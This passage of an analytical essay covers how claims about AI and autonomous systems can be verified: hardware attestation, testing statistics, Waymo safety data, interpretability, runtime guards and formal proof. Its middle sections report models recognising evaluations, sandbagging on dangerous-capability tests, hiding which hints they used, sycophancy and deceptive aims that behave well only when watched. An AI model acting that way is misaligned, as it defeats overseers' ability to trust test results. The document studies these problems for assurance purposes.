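Tracing the commands would show that a person has to press the button, but not whether that person makes a real decision or approves whatever an AI recommends. To find that out, inspectors would have to study how operators work, much as Boeing needed to watch pilots respond to a full set of alarms.

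Weapons are also hard to inspect. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. Petrie and colleagues discuss using their guarantee processors to confirm how a drone is configured, but note that it would be very hard to stop a military from swapping out the chip during a conflict.

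### Could rivals trust each other's claims?

The main argument for this work is that it could let people check claims without learning secrets. Developers do not want to hand over their weights, and auditors do not want to reveal their tests. The problem is worse between rival states. Each might accept limits on its own AI if it could be sure the other was complying, but ordinary inspections could expose military and commercial secrets. Petrie and colleagues argue that a trusted third party could solve this, but that no institution has the trust of all the major powers, so they want hardware to play that role.

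Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine special-purpose monitoring hardware with a shared data centre that both sides had checked. They find reason for optimism in the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

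The IFP essay compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers couldn't reliably tell how far a car had been driven. The comparison is a good one, but an odometer doesn't show whether the brakes work. Baker and colleagues make the same point about treaties. Even if inspectors can confirm that a model stayed below a limit on computation or test scores, someone still has to work out whether that limit addresses the danger.

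Hardware evidence also covers only hardware that people know about. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden H100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days, and reports from every declared data centre would still be accurate. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. Besides chips, taps and sensors, they recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need much less new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

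Supply chains are another weakness, because a state may not trust chips that a rival's companies designed or built. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If the verifier requires all three reports to agree, an attacker would have to compromise all three to forge a result, which has about a 0.01% chance. But the weights and the test would then be on three systems, any of which could leak them, so the chance of a leak rises from 5% to about 14%. Cankaya instead proposes that each side recompute and cross-check the results on its own equipment, so that they don't have to rely on a chip they both trust.

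An owner with enough skill and money may be able to physically tamper with its own chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA's protections do not cover.

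## Which claims need behavioural evaluation, and how far can it go?

An attested report can prove that a model scored 99% on a test, but people still have to decide what to test and how to interpret the score. Many of the claims people care about most, such as "this model refuses dangerous requests", have no formal specification that a verifier could check, so the evidence for them has to come from behavioural evaluation. How much that evaluation can show depends mainly on how rare the failures need to be and how closely the tests resemble real use.

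### Claims without an adequate specification

Engineers have to test whether a network recognises pedestrians by running it on images that people have labelled. They can prove that small changes to an image will not change the network's label, but this doesn't show that the original label was right. The test images need to include unusual cases, like the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, whom Uber's software never labelled as a pedestrian.

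To test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, evaluators send it many requests and judge its replies. A developer could prove that a filter blocks every message containing a listed phrase, but that wouldn't cover every dangerous request, because the danger depends on meaning and context, and people can reword a request endlessly. Evaluators also have to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

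Part of honest reporting is easy to formalise. If an agent reports that its program passed every test, a short script can compare the report with the test log. But honesty also covers what the agent leaves out and whether its explanation matches how it reached its answer. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave hints to models that write out their reasoning. The models often used a hint without mentioning it.

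**Pursuing the intended goal.** Developers can rarely write down everything users want, which is why the coding agent's empty key-value store could pass its tests. Many goals can also produce the same behaviour in every situation the developers have tried, so evaluators have to construct situations in which those goals would lead to different actions. They can never construct all such situations.

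Saying that a controller **lacks a dangerous capability** means that every possible attempt to use the capability would fail. A single success disproves this claim. Failed attempts support it only to the extent that the evaluators tried hard, and someone might later succeed with a better prompt or a new tool.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a controller passes n tests in a row, and let p be its chance of failing each one. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same expression appears in Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study of flight software. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

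(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, meaning that if the rate were higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

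Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem differently. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program with 1,000 clean hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a 95% chance of lasting another 53.

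Both results assume that the tests are a random sample of real use, that the failure rate stays constant, and that evaluators notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction s of failures, the 95% limit rises to

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

An automated grader that misses half of a model's dangerous replies therefore doubles the limit.

The formula doesn't apply when someone is deliberately looking for failures. Bak and Tran's backwards search found near-collisions at speeds where random simulation had found none. A model might fail on only one in a million ordinary requests but fail almost every time for someone who has found wording that triggers the failure.

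### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at the airliner target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

To demonstrate this rate by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, and calculated that testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

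The number of decisions matters too. A flight-control program might process ten inputs a second, and it can fail on any of them. For a system with the same target that receives only one input a day, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of about 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that this is optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

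Faster computers have since made large numbers of simulated tests much easier to run. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has improved matters, but argue that engineers now have to ask whether the simulator gives the program realistic inputs and whether the software that checks the results is correct. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, and that they had not set a fixed number for it.

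Behavioural evaluation can support some claims about AI models. A developer could run three million tests to show that a model gives dangerous replies to fewer than one in a million ordinary requests, if the grading is reliable. That rate may still be too high. If people sent the model 100 million requests a day, one in a million would mean 100 dangerous replies daily.

### Fixing faults and knowing the design

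Developers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, which ought to make the software more reliable than its test record suggests. But the gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures during the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and the total testing time was 22 times that estimate. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but the total testing time was 70 times the new estimate. Early testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running.

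Engineers can justify stronger claims from testing if they already have good reasons to trust the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how this works for aircraft. For an observer who starts with no information, n hours without a failure give only an even chance of another n. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no faults, the same n hours make another 10n without a failure likely. Manufacturers can also begin with a small fleet. They might test for 10,000 hours to justify 100,000 hours of flying in the first year, then use that year's experience to justify the next.

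A developer's good reputation is a weaker substitute. If all ten systems built with a development method have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a one-in-12 chance that the next will fall short, assuming the projects are similar and the observer knows nothing else.

Learned controllers don't fit the aircraft approach well. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand a learned component's internal workings well enough for this approach, so the evidence for the component has to come mostly from its record.

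### What driverless-car data show

Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. Using 10 for simplicity, the 3/n rule gives the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a fatal crash to support each of these claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim about fatal crashes | Miles needed without one |
| --- | --- |
| No more frequent than with human drivers | 300 million |
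| 10 times less frequent | 3 billion |
| 100 times less frequent | 30 billion |
| 1,000 times less frequent | 300 billion |

A fleet that had some fatal crashes could still support these claims, but it would have to drive further. The last two rows are relevant because the public may not accept a fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be "nowhere near good enough", and they suggest 100 or even 1,000 times better as a plausible target. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so 300 billion miles is nearly a tenth of their driving that year.

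Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the rate above, human drivers would have about 2.7 fatal crashes over that distance, so even zero fatal crashes would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo agrees that it has driven too little to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and does not report them separately.

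Less severe crashes happen more often, so a shorter record can support conclusions about them. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Its published differences and percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
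| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide, even with only three crashes. If the human figure of 58 is accurate, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also provides independent evidence, from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would typically report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The difference varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall, very close to Waymo's own figure for a longer period.

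Companies have to report even minor crashes, whereas people often don't, so to make the comparison the researchers had to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each of 736 crashes. They decided that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying study, says this method won't be sustainable as fleets grow. The researchers also couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

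One possible objection is that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes with injuries partly because many of them are empty and have no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that the company's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo has a good answer, which is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries.

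The choice of human drivers matters more. Waymo's comparison includes people who were drunk, tired or distracted. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard, but Waymo says there is not enough mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate for them. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. That evidence covers the whole service, including the remote staff who help the cars, so it doesn't show how safe the learned software would be on its own.

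### When the software or the road changes

The 3/n rule assumes a constant failure rate, but new software can change that rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. Without other evidence about the repair, engineers can regain their confidence only by running the new version for a long time.

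Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because, it says, splitting them would weaken the statistics and recent miles count for more as the fleet has grown. Both points are reasonable, but the result is still an average over past versions. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), makes the same criticism.

Suppose a new release has driven 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have about 2.1 such crashes over that distance, so a release only as safe as they are would have a 12% chance of having none. The company could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that the update had eliminated its safety advantage over human drivers. It would need other evidence, such as simulations and tests of the changed parts. Waymo says it evaluates every release before deploying it, but the update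 that led its cars to pass stopped school buses still reached most of the fleet.

A record can also fail to carry over to new conditions. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because it has driven few miles on them.

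Waymo's cars handled some freeway hazards badly. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that in April 2026 Waymo began reviewing six events in which its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and began resuming them in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

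California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the company's corrective actions. Waymo responded that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

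The ban is compatible with Waymo's good safety record. The record covers different roads, and a crash count leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. If regulators waited for enough freeway crashes to reach statistical significance, people would be hurt before they acted.

### Models that recognise tests

A general-purpose AI model may be able to detect when someone is testing it. If it then behaves differently, its test results are no longer a fair sample of its behaviour in use.

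Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a measure called AUC, compared with 0.92 for people. AUC is the chance that a rater gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher likelihood of being a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Newer models are more capable, so 0.83 may understate what current models can do.

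This result does not show that models notice tests without being asked, or that noticing a test changes their behaviour. However, a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues, cited by Konrad and colleagues, found that people can prompt or train language models to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally elsewhere. Selective behaviour is therefore possible, but the study doesn't establish how often it arises without such prompting or training.

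The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the 95% limit on its failure rate there becomes

p ≈ 3/((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 clean tests (r = 0.9), the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the clean record provides no limit. Evaluators usually don't know r, so they can't simply correct for it.

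The possibility that a model recognises a test weakens some claims more than others. It hardly matters for a network that only labels pedestrians. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it has the capability whether or not it recognised the test, but if it fails, evaluators can't be sure that it tried. Claims that a model is honest or pursues the intended goal are most at risk, because a model with a different goal could have a reason to behave well while people are watching.

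Developers can also study how a model behaves in real use, where there is no test for it to recognise. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the public had encountered the model's sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users. Such monitoring finds problems only after people have encountered them, and only if somebody notices. Konrad and colleagues cite research which found that training a model on human feedback can make its wrong answers to difficult questions more convincing to human evaluators. In the earlier formula, this lowers s, the fraction of failures that evaluators catch.

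### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations. It might let inspectors learn a model's goals without relying on how the model behaves in a test. It could also help engineers understand a model well enough to trust its design before testing it, as they can with an aircraft.

Konrad and colleagues cite work identifying internal features and circuits that predict a language model's behaviour in ways that surface statistics do not. They accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims.

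But a clean inspection is reassuring only if the method would probably have found a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a deceptive aim, and that an inspection method catches 80% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If the method catches only 20% of deceptive models, the chance falls only to about 8.2%. To measure the detection rate, researchers need models they already know are deceptive. They would probably have to train these on purpose, and a deceptive aim that arose by accident might look different inside the model. Interpretability can't replace testing altogether, because researchers have to test the inspection methods too.

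Developers may also be unable to fix a problem they find. Konrad and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Basu and colleagues of a language model in a clinical setting. Researchers' ability to detect hazard information inside the model exceeded the model's ability to reflect it in its output by 53 percentage points. The study's title states that the methods "cannot correct language model errors". Konrad and colleagues also cite benchmarks on which ordinary prompting and further training steered models better than a leading interpretability technique did.

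### The case for authorising specific uses

More broadly, Konrad and colleagues use the term "open-box fallacy" for treating an understanding of a model's internals as the decisive condition for deploying it. They argue that this understanding is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient because a well-understood model can still do harm if nobody monitors its use or takes responsibility for it.

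Konrad and colleagues want institutions to authorise specific uses of a model instead of the model as a whole, partly because a model's abilities vary a great deal between similar tasks. In a field experiment with consultants, AI improved the work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

They also compare AI with human experts. A hospital that lets a surgeon operate relies on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, legal liability and the power to withdraw permission, and doesn't need a theory of how the surgeon thinks.

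They propose six conditions for authorising a use:

- a defined domain
- independent checks on the outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing permission

Each of the six conditions scores 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the lowest of these. A model with excellent test results but no monitoring would score 0, and nobody could authorise its use. Konrad and colleagues call this scheme "calibrated verification", using "verification" much more broadly than to mean checking a part against its specification.

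Many existing systems would fail. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 (9%) had documents describing a prospective study of the device's performance after release. California's treatment of Waymo is closer to what they want, since regulators withdrew permission to drive on freeways while the cars continued to operate on city streets.

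Konrad and colleagues ask for a statistically valid monitoring plan, but they leave the hardest statistical question to the institutions that apply the scheme. Those institutions must decide how rare a failure the plan should be able to detect. A plan that could reliably detect a rise in minor injuries might be far too small to detect a rise in deaths.

#### The reply from deception

The best objection to Konrad and colleagues, which they discuss themselves, is that interpretability is necessary for detecting deceptive aims. A model that behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested could get excellent results until it failed in a case that mattered. The comparison with surgeons is also weaker here, because medical boards have long experience of how people behave when nobody is watching, and a dishonest surgeon is one person, whereas a model can have many identical copies. Withdrawing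 permission helps only if people notice the harm while it is still limited.

Konrad and colleagues answer that the 53-point gap shows that understanding a model does not imply being able to control it. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a use mainly needs to detect a problem, and can refuse permission even if nobody can fix it. The clinical result arguably supports the other side, because researchers found information inside the model that its output did not reflect.

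Konrad and colleagues concede that evidence about a model's internals is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal, so much of the disagreement is about which uses meet that condition. If a model drafts letters that a person reads before sending, checking its performance is probably enough. It probably isn't enough for an agent that takes thousands of consequential actions that nobody reviews, and an inspection of the agent's internals that found no problems could not yet make up for that. Under Konrad and colleagues' rule, where nobody has a plausible way to check a model's outputs, the model may advise a named person who remains accountable, but may not act by itself.

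## Can verified guards or formal models of the world make proof enough?

If neither tests nor inspections of a network's internals can justify letting an agent act unreviewed, engineers could instead put a runtime guard between the controller and the world and verify the guard. A more ambitious option is to write a formal model of the world and require a proof, within that model, that the AI's actions are safe.

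### How a runtime guard works

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a guard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, then took over, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its response did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying, so it could do the same for an aircraft flown by a neural network.

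Many guards follow a design called the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. They work in a cycle:

1. The controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this action would lead to.
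3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The controller gets control back once the system is safe and stable.

A guard has to keep the system recoverable, not just check that the next state is harmless. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it satisfies the safety constraints, and "recoverable" if the fallback can keep the system in recoverable states from then on.

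For the braking car, suppose the fallback brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay. At speed v and distance x from the obstacle, the car is recoverable if x is at least v²/16. The guard checks every 0.2 seconds. The car is 31 m away and moving at 20 m/s when its controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². By the next check it would be 26.96 m away and need 26.01 m to stop, so the guard allows this. The controller then proposes the same acceleration, which would leave the car 22.84 m away and needing 27.04 m to stop. The guard brakes instead, and the car stops about 95 cm from the obstacle.

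Braking this late is uncomfortable. A barrier-function filter intervenes earlier by making the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system safe. Let h = x − v²/16 be the car's spare distance. The filter chooses the acceleration a closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive constant. The spare distance can then shrink only slowly as it approaches zero. (The function −h plays the same role as the barrier certificate B described earlier.) For this car, the condition becomes

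a ≤ 8(kh/v − 1)

If k is 1 per second and the car is moving at 20 m/s with 20 m to spare, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 10 m to spare it must brake at 4 m/s², and with none it must brake at the full 8 m/s².

Researchers often call a guard a "shield" when it operates while a network is learning by trial and error. Suppose a robot is learning to move around a floor with a staircase. Before each move, the shield removes any option that would make a fall unavoidable, and the robot chooses from the rest. The robot can then make mistakes without falling downstairs, as long as the shield's map of the floor is right.

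### What engineers must prove about a guard

| Part | What has to be true | How it could fail in the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision module | It allows only actions that leave the system recoverable at the next check | It ignores the distance covered between checks |
| Switch | The fallback's command takes effect in time, and control returns only when the system is recoverable | The computer crashes just before the car has to brake |
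| Fallback | It keeps the system recoverable from every recoverable state | It releases the brakes too early |
| Sensors and equations | They describe the real system to within a stated error | The road is wet, or the sensor misses the obstacle |

Engineers can prove much of what the first three rows require, but they must establish the last by measurement. The switch is easy to neglect. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the decision module or the fallback, the plant is unprotected.

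The recoverable states can also be hard to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) calls this difficulty the main constraint on safe switching. If engineers include too many states, the guard may intervene too late, and if they include too few, it will interrupt the controller unnecessarily.

A guard has one large advantage over a proof about the controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guard does not become harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they update the controller. This would be very useful to a company that regularly retrains its driving software. But Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers who use a guard still need some confidence in the controller.

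The guarantee still depends on the equations. On the wet road, where full braking gives only 4 m/s², the guarded car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Engineers could design the guard for braking at 4 m/s² on every road, but it would then require at least 50 m of clear road at 20 m/s, even in dry weather.

Guards can also cause harm by blocking the right action, as the A320's landing logic did when it delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers at Warsaw.

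### Checking the fallback while it runs

The original Simplex design needs a verified fallback, which may be hard to build for a complicated plant. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the fallback's plans during operation:

1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends the command into a complete plan that should end somewhere permanently safe. A car might pull over and stop, for example.
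3. The decision module simulates the plan, or calculates every state it could lead to if there are disturbances.
4. If the plan is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the cycle starts again.

The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. This safety proof holds however badly the controller and fallback behave, but it requires a correct decision module and an accurate model of the plant.

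A decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy the same theorem while making the controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the controller's commands always go through if it always proposes recoverable commands and the fallback and decision module are ideal.

They tested the design on simulated groups of F-16s flown by neural networks. In one scenario, 15 aircraft had to cross a circle. Two collided without the guard, but with it all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and fell into a roundabout-like pattern. The networks still gave occasional unsafe commands, so the result is good evidence that a guard can make up for an imperfect controller when the model is accurate.

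The design also needs a final state in which the system can stay safe indefinitely. Aircraft can fly in separate circles until people intervene. A software agent can often stop and wait, but it cannot take back an email it has sent or recover a deleted file that had no backup. A guard for such an agent would have to decide which irreversible actions matter and block them in advance.

### Trusting the learned part as little as possible

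Bloomfield and Rushby would build the whole safety case around guards. They consider learned components too opaque to assure directly, so they treat them as unreliable, much as engineers already treat commercial software of unknown quality, and surround them with simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional methods. They call this the "dependability" perspective, in contrast to the "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to train, test and restrict the learned component until people can rely on it.

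The case for guards is strong when conventional software can enforce the safety requirement by itself. Suppose an AI-controlled drone has to stay within a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Neither system needs information about how the AI works. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track instead of a shared road.

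Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the main weakness of their approach. A guard for a car on public roads needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding them generally takes learned perception. If the guard gets its list of objects from the same perception software as the controller, both will miss any pedestrian who isn't on the list. Even a perfectly verified guard in Uber's car could have received the same unstable labels as the rest of the software.

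Bloomfield and Rushby consider two ways around this. The first is a guard that uses a simple sensor and conventional software, like many emergency braking systems. Engineers can assure such a guard, but it is crude. They cite a study that sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories, and emergency braking addresses only some of those. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections.

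Alternatively, the guard could have its own learned perception. If two systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. But some people are hard for any system to detect. If the second system misses 1% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million, or 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to confirm that the failures are independent.

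They prefer to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system makes small corrections when it deviates, and a strongly assured shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, a second learned system could handle most hazards smoothly, with a conventional emergency brake as backup. The second system needs only modest assurance because its job is to keep emergency stops rare. The design is sensible, but the strong assurance covers only the hazards that the emergency brake can detect and prevent.

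### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose guards on every machine that a powerful AI could use to cause a catastrophe. Programs would carry formal proofs that they meet their specifications, and secure hardware would refuse to run programs without valid proofs. DNA synthesis machines, drones and the chips that run AI would all check for compliance before acting.

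People would write the specifications, with help from AI. AI would find the algorithms and write the code and the proofs, but it would not write the proof checker. This division of labour works because proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker for mathematics that is only 300 lines long. Anyone who trusts those 300 lines can accept a proof that passes the check, even if they don't trust the AI that wrote it.

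They expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms during training, and AI would then turn those algorithms into ordinary code. Nobody has shown that this works for something as complicated as a large language model.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement does not follow from a set of axioms, there is some situation in which the axioms are true and the statement is false. They conclude that if a system cannot be proved safe, there must be a way to make it unsafe, which a powerful AI may find.

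This reasoning works for a finite program that the axioms describe completely, but it is weaker for a physical machine. If the axioms leave out a fact about the machine, a safety proof may be impossible even though the machine is safe. More worryingly, a proof may exist while an attacker exploits something the axioms describe wrongly.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework with Tegmark and Omohundro among its authors. It has three components, each of which can be more or less rigorous:

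| Component | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's actions | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | Detailed formal rules covering many kinds of harm |
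| Verifier | Establishes how well the AI meets the specification within the model | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

Their "safety specification" describes effects in the world, so it corresponds to Jackson and Zave's requirement R, and the world model supplies the domain assumptions W. The verifier would show that R follows from W and the AI's behaviour. A successful proof would therefore improve on a proof about the network alone by covering claims 3 and 4 in the chain together and making explicit which assumptions must be confirmed under claim 5.

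Under the framework, a proven limit on the probability of harm is enough, without certainty, and the AI can remain uninterpretable if the verifier can check its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also want runtime monitors that compare the world with the model and switch to a backup when the two don't match, much as in Simplex.

They give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If an AI is provably safe within the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

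(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5% probability of safety for the hour. Meeting the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours would require an ε of about one in 36 trillion. By the 3/n rule, showing this by observation alone would take about 108 trillion steps without a modelling error. That is three billion hours, as long as it would take to test the controller directly.

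The proof therefore moves the burden of testing from the controller to the model. This may still be worthwhile, because engineers can use physics to justify a model in ways they cannot for a network's weights, and they can reuse one model for many controllers. Many modelling errors would also be harmless, so the true risk could be much lower than the formula allows.

### Objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

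Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can reduce the relevant parts of the world to symbols accurately enough. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to look for bugs in the rover's software, but proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

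Biology would be much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety, which Dickson takes to mean predicting whether a new sequence could harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need accurate data about the starting state of whatever they simulate, and someone would have to confirm that the actual machine is the one described in the proof.

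In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels, with a substantial gap between each and the next: the properties people want, the system's specification, its implementation, and reality. A proof about code closes the gap between specification and implementation, which is claim 3 in the chain of claims. The gap between properties and specification corresponds to claim 4, and the gap between implementation and reality to claims 1, 2 and 5.

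Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains a widely used tool for testing software against stated properties, but objects to claiming too much for verification. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model has "just moved" the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world, and that the time might be better spent analysing the threats directly.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a case in which researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris and checked them with both proofs and runtime monitors. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The monitors detected faults that the researchers introduced deliberately, which supports using monitors alongside proofs.

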